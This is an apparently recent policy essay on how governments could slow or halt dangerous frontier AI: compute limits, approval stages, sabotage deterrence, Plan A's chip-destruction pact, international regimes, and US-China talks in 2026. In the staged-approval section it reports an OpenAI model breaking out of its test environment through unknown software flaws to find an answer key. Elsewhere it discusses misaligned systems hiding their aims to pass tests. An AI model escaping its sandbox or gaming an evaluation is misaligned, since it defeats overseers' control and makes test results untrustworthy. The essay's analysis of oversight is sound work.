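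A limit on scale doesn't require anyone to judge which projects are dangerous. Limits on training compute become outdated as methods improve, but Kokotajlo suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power instead. He guesses that frontier companies spend perhaps half of it on research and training. His rule would require them to use 80% to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. For a company of fixed size, that would cut research computing by 60%, and he thinks it might slow progress by 25% or 50%. A regulator could enforce the rule without much expertise. But the rule would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, and a large company could still do something very dangerous with 20% of its chips. Kokotajlo offers the idea off the top of his head, and it probably deserves more work.

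### Before training, before use and before release

A regulator has the most control and the least evidence before training begins. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal its weights or test it, and the regulator has to rely on the developer's plans and on results from smaller models. Once the model exists, testers can examine it, but the developer can also use it to speed up its own research, and someone could steal its weights. Both dangers may have existed for months before a public release.

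A check at release comes too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and look for an answer key.

The same thing can happen during training, because a model that learns by trial and reward has to act to learn, often with access to code and other tools. So a regulator would have to approve the test and training environments before any agent runs in them. It would need to know what the agents could reach, who was watching them, and how quickly somebody could cut them off. Before internal use, the regulator would make a separate approval decision, with access to the finished model and a safety case.

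One approval at each stage may still not be enough. Kokotajlo thinks a company that saw its auditors once a month could do as it liked between visits, or pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. He would have research data centres publish their activity in real time, so that anyone with the expertise could raise an alarm. But incautious developers could read this too. Karnofsky warns that information about avoiding misaligned AI often overlaps with information about building powerful AI, and he would share such material with cautious developers first.

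### Responses in order of force

The mildest response is to ask questions. In the continual-learning episode, American experts notice the Chinese company's results, the Chinese regulator sees no problem, and the dispute ends with the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. A regulator can also impose conditions, as the American government did with Fable, or order a delay for more testing.

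If a developer refuses to stop, suppliers can stop selling it chips. Karnofsky suggests a milder version in which large cloud companies favour developers that a monitoring agency has endorsed. Either measure would take months to affect a company with a full data centre, because it could keep using the chips it already has.

Remote shutdown would work much faster. Designers would build chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code, so whoever issued the codes could halt a chip by withholding them. Karnofsky mentioned this as a speculative possibility, and Plan A would eventually give the United States and China such a switch for each other's chips. The obvious danger is that someone will find a way around the switch before it is needed.

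Stopping a project is fairly simple when it is in the regulator's own country, where a court order and a few police officers are enough. It is harder when a foreign government protects the project. The first option is then sanctions, such as tariffs, export controls or, in Kokotajlo's example, not inviting the country to the next Olympics. The next is sabotage, by hackers or by insiders who corrupt a training run, and the last is a military attack on the data centre.

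A country whose stock of AI chips is growing fast could soon replace chips destroyed in an attack. Suppose a country doubles its stock every year and a rival destroys 90% of it. Over the following year, the country's suppliers would deliver about as many chips as it owned before the attack, so it would have its old stock back after about 11 months. Destroying chip factories as well would lengthen the delay, but it would extend the attack from one project to much of the world's electronics industry.

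### Karnofsky's agency and its drastic measures

Karnofsky imagines an agency that would track the most powerful AI projects and try to censure or shut down dangerous ones. He calls it the IAIA, for International AI Agency, after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a body created by treaty. A non-profit could monitor only the companies that let it in.

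The agency would rely mainly on informal legitimacy, hiring the best experts and arguing its recommendations well until governments followed them by default. The American Congress might authorise the president in advance to act on a formal recommendation. Karnofsky prefers this to an agency that must take set actions in response to listed events, since nobody can list all the dangerous events beforehand.

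He also assumes that both the agency and the leading developer are good in fact as well as in intention, which he acknowledges is rosy. Even a good agency would struggle to build a reputation and could easily lose it. If it prevented a disaster, nobody could be sure there would have been one, whereas a false alarm that cost a company billions of dollars would be obvious to everyone.

If persuasion failed and a catastrophe seemed close, Karnofsky says, the agency might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI worldwide "by any means necessary", including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. He wants people with good existing relationships to approach governments, because otherwise a government might hear only that AI is extremely powerful and hurry to deploy its own before its rivals do.

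As a last resort, he says, the agency and the leading developer might advocate deploying a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe, because otherwise others would deploy something worse. He wants a very high bar for this, since whoever makes the decision will tend to think the world is better off if they act first. In practice, it would be hard to tell whether a developer had met that bar or had only convinced itself that it had.

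### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten one another directly, without an agency. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under their proposal, if one state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* reports the methods they describe, from espionage and blackmailed insiders to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

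MAIM needs no treaty, and rival states don't have to agree on a test of danger, because each one judges for itself. It might therefore work between governments that would never let each other's inspectors in. It could also slow AI without anyone attacking, if the threat were believable enough.

However, the threat is stable only under rather special conditions, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. States have to see one another's projects clearly and be able to damage them. That requires developers' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign governments in. A regulator that imposed strict security standards would make theft harder but weaken this kind of deterrence. The agenda rates the risk of war under threatened sabotage as high, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium.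 MIRI has a rival proposal to defend, an internationally agreed halt, but its point about security seems right.

It is also hard to judge when to attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on a fairly clear signal, since radar can detect missiles and each side knows that the other has radar. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was agreement among a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. AI research also advances in small steps, each slightly more alarming than the last. A state that waited for certainty would probably wait too long, but one that acted early might attack a rival over a research project that was never a bid for dominance.

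If one country attacked another's data centres to stop a dangerous project, the target might see the attack as the start of a war, especially if the data centres were near its capital. It might also hide its next project or give all its remaining chips to its leading developer, which would make the AI race less careful than before.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* tries to reduce this danger by having rivals agree in advance on how to destroy each other's chips. It calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats it as a version of MAIM.

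The arrangement exists because Plan A slows AI research but lets countries keep building data centres. If the deal broke down, everyone could race with far more chips than before. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5^2, or 25, times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5^4, or 625, times faster).

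To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. One method is the remote shutdown switch. The other is to build American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo would use both, since a clever engineer might defeat the switch. He wants destruction to have serious enough consequences that nobody does it over a tariff dispute, but to be bloodless enough that it doesn't start a world war.

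Forethought doubts that a dangerous project would be stopped in time. If detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the violator may have copied its model weights somewhere safe or disabled the off switches in its chips.

Forethought's biggest worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. Under this deal, a country would have to strike first to punish a violation, so the same fear would discourage it from enforcing the deal. China would have another reason to hesitate. Under Plan A it would hold about 20% of the world's compute in 2040, and the United States 35%. After mutual destruction, both countries would fall back on reserves matching their positions before the deal, and China would drop from more than half of America's compute to about a tenth.

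The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be. If other countries decided not to accept those losses, he argues, that would suggest they thought the project would probably turn out fine. Even then, the world would have had several slower years to study the danger, which he considers far better than the present course.

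The threat of destruction is a reasonable defence if governments judge the danger roughly correctly, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. Forethought suggests that countries might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to certify that those AI systems were safe, which they couldn't reliably do for the project they were trying to stop.

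### False alarms and misses

A monitoring body can stop a safe project or miss a dangerous one, and it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other unless it gets better evidence. How much evidence it should demand depends on what it plans to do. Write *p* for the chance that a project is dangerous, *L* for the harm a dangerous project would do, *e* for the chance that a response prevents that harm, and *K* for the cost of the response, including the risk of escalation. The response is worth its cost if

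*p* × *e* × *L* > *K*, or *p* > *K* / (*eL*).

The table applies this with invented numbers, setting the harm from a dangerous project at 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the harm | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and a short delay | 1 | 30% | 0.3% |
| Ordering a domestic project to stop for a year | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| Sabotaging a foreign project | 60 | 50% | 12% |
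| Military strike | 300 | 60% | 50% |

The order of the percentages probably matters, but their exact values don't matter much. A regulator can justify a short delay on a slight suspicion, but a government should have very strong evidence and no gentler option left before it bombs a data centre. A delay that ends automatically unless the regulator renews it would do less harm if the suspicion was wrong, so it would need less evidence.

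A government that applies the formula will get the wrong answer if it counts only the danger from the project or only the danger from stopping it. If *L* is human extinction, almost any evidence seems to justify almost any response, even a strike on a 1% suspicion. But a strike on a nuclear power could also kill a large part of humanity, which increases *K* as well. Karnofsky is right that governments might have to act on limited information, but he doesn't say how limited.

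When few projects are dangerous, even an accurate test can flag mostly safe ones. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 projects, of which five are dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, the test would flag about 54 projects, of which only 4.5 would be dangerous. If the regulator stopped every flagged project, about 92% of the projects it stopped would be safe.

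A second, independent test with the same accuracy would greatly reduce false alarms. About 6.5 projects would fail both tests, and about 62% of those would be dangerous. But a regulator that acted only after two failures would miss about one dangerous project on average, compared with half a project if it acted after the first. Missing even one could be catastrophic, so a sensible regulator would probably delay all 54 projects briefly and save stronger measures for the few that failed twice. The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but a system hiding its aims might pass both for the same reason.

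False alarms do more harm than a regulator might notice. *What Should Be Done* explains that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. It also argues that developers can learn how to make safeguards work only from real use on a large scale. That is a good reason not to delay a chatbot that might help hackers a little, but a poor reason to release a system that might escape control, because developers could have no chance to apply what they learn from the first serious failure.

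### Controlled medicines and global surveillance

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules to those for Xanax to answer critics who fear global surveillance. He separates a rule's direct burdens from what people do to enforce or evade it. The American ban on cocaine led to police raids, drug-sniffing dogs at airports and foreign cartels. Xanax rules brought extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, but they left alone most people who don't manufacture the drug.

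The comparison with Xanax works well for counting chips, because there are even fewer AI chip factories than Xanax factories, and larger companies own them. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone doesn't contain one. A monitoring body could ignore personal devices for now. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could do in secret. Plan A leaves open the option of taxing consumer hardware or redesigning its chips if production seems likely to double.

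The comparison with drug inspection works less well once inspectors check what the chips are computing, because a drug inspector counts pills and doesn't hear what patients tell their doctors. The critique of *AI 2040* argues that the plan would give governments physical access to readable AI traffic in a world where people use AI to run businesses and political campaigns. Worldwide, the plan would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing with a full guarantee that nobody keeps customers' data, and up to 100 billion, a million times as many, with no such guarantee. Sealed rooms and cryptographic proofs might reduce what inspectors see, but they are still prototypes.

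The plan also bans the training of new open-weight models, which Alexander calls a real loss of freedom. Replying to the critique, one of the plan's authors said that the plan would still work fairly well without this ban and with much more private computing. This considerable concession suggests that some of the intrusion isn't necessary. But a commenter on the critique asked why the United States and China would choose the version with privacy when they could agree on the same deal without it. Neither Alexander nor the plan's authors have a very good answer, although the authors argue that other routes to superintelligence would probably bring worse surveillance.

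The comparison fails most clearly for remote shutdown, one of the chip rules Alexander defends. A foreign government can't close every pharmacy in America by withholding a code, but a switch for stopping a dangerous AI project would work just as well in a trade dispute. In the critique's hypothetical example, China depends less on AI chips than the United States does and might gain if both countries' chips were destroyed.

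Officials could also abuse these powers at home, because whoever approves models influences who gets to use them. *What Should Be Done* takes the catastrophic risks seriously but still argues that bad outcomes become much more likely if only a few powerful groups, including the federal government, have access to the best AI. Kokotajlo suggests letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions, and making enough information public for outsiders to object. This would help against a president who wanted to punish a company, but not against a foreign leader who controlled the shutdown codes.

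A government can accept some of these powers without accepting the rest. It can register chips, inspect data centres and require permission for resale without reading anyone's conversations or giving a rival the power to shut chips down. Those rules are similar to the ones for Xanax. Reading AI traffic and shutting down foreign chips need a separate justification, with published standards, a way to appeal and a much higher standard of proof.

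## Proposed regimes and whether rival states would accept them

A government that registers and limits its own chips slows only its own developers. To slow everyone, several governments would have to adopt similar rules and check one another. Five published designs cover most of the range:

- Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies.
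- Haydn Belfield (2025), a British researcher on AI policy, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. He models them on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of tools for halting training above a chosen size.
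- MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with fixed limits. Superintelligence here means AI that is far more capable than people.
- Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a deal between the United States and China to approach superintelligence slowly and in public.

| Design | Who joins | What it covers | What triggers action | Who enforces it | What happens to outsiders |
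|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any country that passes certification | National regulation of civilian AI | A country's rules fall below the standard | Members, through trade | Members refuse their AI-based goods and may refuse them chips |
| Belfield | Any country that accepts the agency's checks | National regulation and advanced chips | A country fails certification | Countries that export chips | They can't import advanced chips |
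| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ideally every country | Chips, from factory to use | Training above a compute limit | Regulators and exporters, helped by limits built into chips | Export controls cut off their chip supply |
| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training, small clusters and dangerous research | Training or research beyond fixed limits | Members | They lose access to chips and face intervention if they approach superintelligence |
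| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Nearly all AI chips and all AI research | Undeclared chips or unapproved development | The two governments | They get new chips only under licence |

### Certifying countries and trading chips for oversight

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a new organisation would check whether a country's AI rules meet a minimum standard and whether its regulator enforces them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI in countries that failed, and could also stop selling those countries chips. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits national aviation regulators, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall short.

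The best argument for certification is that each government stays in charge of its own companies. The organisation would assess dozens of regulators instead of thousands of developers, and foreign inspectors might never need access to a model's weights. But certification works only if members are willing to punish the countries that matter most, including the United States and China. AI will soon play some part in making most goods, so banning such goods from either country would start a trade war that few governments would choose. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the secret military projects that rivals would probably fear most.

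Belfield proposes a more specific reward, which is access to advanced chips. His agency would check national regulation, and only countries that passed could import the chips. This copies the bargain in the NPT, under which countries accept inspections and give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. It could also build on existing export controls.

However, as China learns to make more of its own advanced chips, it loses less by staying out of such a regime. It also has reason to doubt that the regime would be neutral. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces today's American chip controls partly to the idea of compute governance, combined with a gradual shift towards treating China as its main target. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than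 a project run by one company or country, but it would exclude China.

### Halting large training runs

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their Pause Button to income tax. An employer withholds tax before paying its workers, and auditors later look for any tax the employer missed. Similarly, chips with built-in limits or licences would block a forbidden training run before it started, and inspectors would look for runs the chips failed to block. The main advantage is that the limits act before a dangerous model exists.

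Regulatory proposals have included a limit of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and one of 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. These limits are poorly matched. At the H100 speed used earlier, the cluster limit allows 100,000 chips, which could reach the training limit in about three days. A regulator would have to set the cluster limit far lower for it to constrain training runs much.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have an expert panel that could lower the training limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute. This is a sensible response to improving algorithms, though the panel could react only to improvements it knew about. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and don't assume that governments are willing to use it. Their paper is therefore more useful as a list of what a pause would need than as a deal to propose to two presidents.

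MIRI's draft is much closer to something governments could sign. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one three-hundredth the size of this year's largest. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility.

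These limits leave a large margin for error. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Even several hidden clusters of that size could not get near the current frontier with today's methods. Nobody would have to prove that a particular project was dangerous, and people could keep using existing AI systems. MIRI's researchers believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now.

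The margin would disappear if researchers kept finding ways to train powerful models with less compute, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban is the draft's weakest part, because much of the forbidden research would look like ordinary computer science. The cluster limit is also so low that many universities and medium-sized companies would need to register, since 16 H100s cost about $640,000 at the $40,000 per chip given earlier. These burdens might be reasonable if MIRI is right about the danger of extinction, but few governments agree, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

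### Plan A and the reasons for not waiting too long

Plan A allows far more AI development than MIRI's treaty. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. Frontier AI then advances slowly until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. It stays at that level until 2040, when developers move on to superintelligence.

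Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets out how the deal would work. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes these steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips, using data centres' visible size and manufacturers' sales records, and expect to find about 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
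4. They install monitoring equipment, which might take one or two years to get ready.

The plan's public research would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This is meant to keep one company or government from building the only superintelligences, which, according to the plan, could let a few people effectively rule the world even if the systems obeyed them perfectly. A simple halt would leave that danger for later.

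According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan has an end date because agreements fall apart and because hidden chips and better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. Successive nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan therefore tries to use the delay while the agreement is still strong.

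Critics doubt that governments would behave this well. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo told the outlet that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. He and his coauthors call the plan a recommendation and don't expect it to happen. They also wrote out, year by year, how it could succeed while other countries tried to cheat.

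But they assume that America makes wise choices throughout, which leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem. A deal is not very robust if it works only when one of its two main parties stays unusually wise through three or four presidential elections. The intrusive monitoring and the threat to destroy chips, discussed in the previous section, would make it even harder for a president to win support for the deal.

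### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of these designs draw on nuclear arms control, which shows that enemies can inspect each other's most sensitive sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for restraining the leading powers, though, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement that exempted them would leave most of the danger in place. The American and Soviet missile treaties are a closer match because both leading powers accepted limits.

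Even those treaties addressed an easier problem. A bomb needs about as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold a year. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel is usually far below weapons grade, but there is no equivalent measurement for AI chips. Limiting warheads also cost the economy very little because they have no commercial market, whereas limits on AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

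Coming second may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country with a few hundred nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, but nobody knows whether a country six months behind in AI could deter the leader.

In one respect, agreement is easier to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons, because a misaligned AI might attack its owner of its own accord. A government that took this risk seriously would have a selfish reason not to build such a system, even if it could cheat without getting caught.

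Chinese officials may also see Cold War arms control differently from their American counterparts. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but China may be reluctant to follow the example of a rival that signed treaties and later collapsed.

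### When mutual restraint holds

A payoff table shows why two countries might both want a pause and still fail to keep one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each outcome a value that combines the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the influence a country would have over AI, and the cost of development. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
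|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's example, two countries each get 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. But each country gains by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Without monitoring, both therefore advance. The numbers are illustrative and no data support them, but their ordering seems plausible for two governments that want to survive and also want to win.

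Monitoring changes the choice if the honest country can restart its own programme in time after discovering that its rival has cheated. The cheater then ends up in an ordinary race, worth 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2,

which requires *q* to be at least about 32%.

Cheating has to be discovered before it gives the cheater a lasting advantage. If a country that got caught still kept enough of its head start to receive a payoff of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the chance of discovery would have to be 58%. If it kept 2.5 or more, even certain discovery would not give it a reason to stay honest. An agreement is therefore easier to maintain if a short lead in AI is worth little. According to Rhodium Group, a central question for American chip policy is likewise whether AI that builds its own successors would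 give the front-runner a decisive lead or have effects that arrive gradually.

A 32% chance of discovery is surprisingly low, but it deters only a government that sees the payoffs as Gan's model does. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. At the start of the pause in Gan's model, inspectors have 12 months to discover a breakout in time to help. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone. At Gan's assumed prices, that would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Monitoring meant to prevent even one fatal project would therefore have to be much more effective, or much cheaper, than monitoring meant only to deter two calculating governments.

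Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter as much as inspectors' ability to detect violations. The table assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe if one country advances alone. With everything else unchanged, a government that believed this risk was above 34% would value a secret advance less than honest restraint, so it would have no reason to cheat while its rival kept the agreement.

Greater fear can also weaken an agreement that depends on the threat to restart, since a frightened country may prefer to stay paused even after it catches its rival cheating. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a full race, the threat isn't believable until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The agreement then remains worth its monitoring cost only until month 10.4.

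### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Data centres keep growing during a pause unless the agreement also limits chip production. A country that breaks the agreement later therefore has more computing power and can advance faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If both countries complied with the pause for a year, it would then need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's models had improved.

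As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to do more, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan puts that point at 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the countries never sign. If the honest country needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both sides also commit to equal, verified safety research, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

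Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, while Forethought's figures for Plan A imply a doubling about every 13 months between 2033 and 2040, so the deal would probably last longer than his example suggests. It would still fall well short of 60 months, and cheaper verification alone may not make up the difference. A cap on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their tools, would limit the growth in compute more directly, but it would also remove much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

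These dates depend on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a follower gains a valuable advantage as soon as it passes the leader's frozen models. But in the same example, if the leader restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would not benefit from cheating.

### What the leader and the follower want

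The leader mainly needs to know that the follower isn't catching up in secret. In return, it has to let inspectors near its own models and methods, which are more advanced, so it has more to lose from a leak. Openness usually benefits the follower. In Gan's example, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from what it learns from the leader. By that measure, Plan A's public research would be an enormous concession by the United States, which is one reason China might accept it. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it.

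China, as the follower, has a different reason to want thorough inspections, because the same rate of error would worry it much more than it would worry the United States. Rhodium estimates that the United States will have six times China's computing power in 2027. If each country then hid 1.5% of its chips, America's hidden chips would equal about 9% of China's total, while China's would equal only 0.25% of America's.

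Under a simple pause, the leading country stays ahead. Suppose both countries expect the leader to end up with 55% of the influence over AI and the follower 45%, whether they race or pause. In Gan's model, the follower then has less to gain from the agreement and more to gain from cheating, and the limit drops from 18.9 months to 10.8. If the agreement instead promised each country half the influence, the same formulas would put the limit back at about 18 months. The pause would be worth slightly less to the leader, but the leader would still do more than twice as well as in a race.

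The two sides may want to sign at different times. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States therefore has good reason to want an agreement while it is well ahead, while China has good reason to wait until that lead has shrunk.

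### Threats, preparation and doubt

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to pace AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most obvious thing to throttle is Chinese companies' access to American chips and computing power.

A threat like this lowers the follower's payoff from racing in the payoff table. If it lowered that payoff by 0.2, the agreement would last about 22 months instead of 18.9, according to Gan's formulas. But a threat helps only if the United States would lift the restrictions in return for a deal, because restrictions that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to sign. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would make later threats to restrict them less effective.

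The Institute for Progress, an American research group, proposes preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the costs, especially if governments regulate badly. They would speed up work on verification so that governments that distrust each other could make a deal later, and they would use diplomacy to keep that option open. If a slowdown became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

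This is probably the easiest position to defend, because verification tools take years to develop and cost little compared with the data centres they would monitor. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. A longer lead would give inspectors more time to catch a cheater. But China might then expect to stay behind, so the United States would also have to offer terms that China could accept.

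Others think a serious deal is unlikely. A former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, judged China to have little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. The article appeared before the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column published in the Hindustan Times around the start of December, notes calls in foreign-policy journals for the two countries to manage AI together, but says there is little evidence so far that China is interested.

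There are also people in Washington who would not want a deal even if China offered one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads American relations with China, regards the technological lead of American companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This makes sense for cyberattacks, but a lead does not reduce the chance that an American model escapes control.

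The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes a smaller step. American and Chinese officials would use their talks to agree on how to define urgent safety problems, share some research and look for further measures. The talks would not commit either side to inspections, but they might reveal whether the two governments fear the same things, which would affect their incentives more than most treaty clauses would.

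### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, mostly about warning each other of accidents. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name follows the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term too (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

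Bessent described the US-China dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two countries would share methods for testing AI models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could eventually help inspectors agree on what counts as dangerous, and the channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack.

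Six days later, the Commerce Department published its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, and warns that the rule may just move the business from Malaysia to data centres in the United States. That would have some benefit for monitoring, because an American cloud company can see which chips its customer is using and turn them off, which it cannot do with chips in a Chinese data centre.

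In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American government allows Chinese companies to rent computing power from large American cloud providers. The United States then goes from having 7 times as much computing power as China in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times as much by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes. The smaller gap would give China less reason to refuse a deal, but the United States would have less time to respond if China cheated.

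The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent is therefore involved in both the talks and the restrictions, which is roughly the combination Salib's argument requires. But the administration has not publicly offered to relax the restrictions in return for a slowdown. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule.

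Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

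Trump's position is unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. VOA reports that at the same summit he said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he also said that superintelligence needed watching. Both statements could be true if he wants each country to regulate itself, but then neither country would be able to check the other.

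American politics could push policy towards a pause in AI development or towards tighter controls on China. The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that the new Congress will be tougher on China, with further export controls in the annual defence bill. Combining an American pause with tighter controls would fit the argument, described by Rhodium Group, that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. This approach would not require China's agreement, but it would not give the United States inspectors in Chinese data centres.

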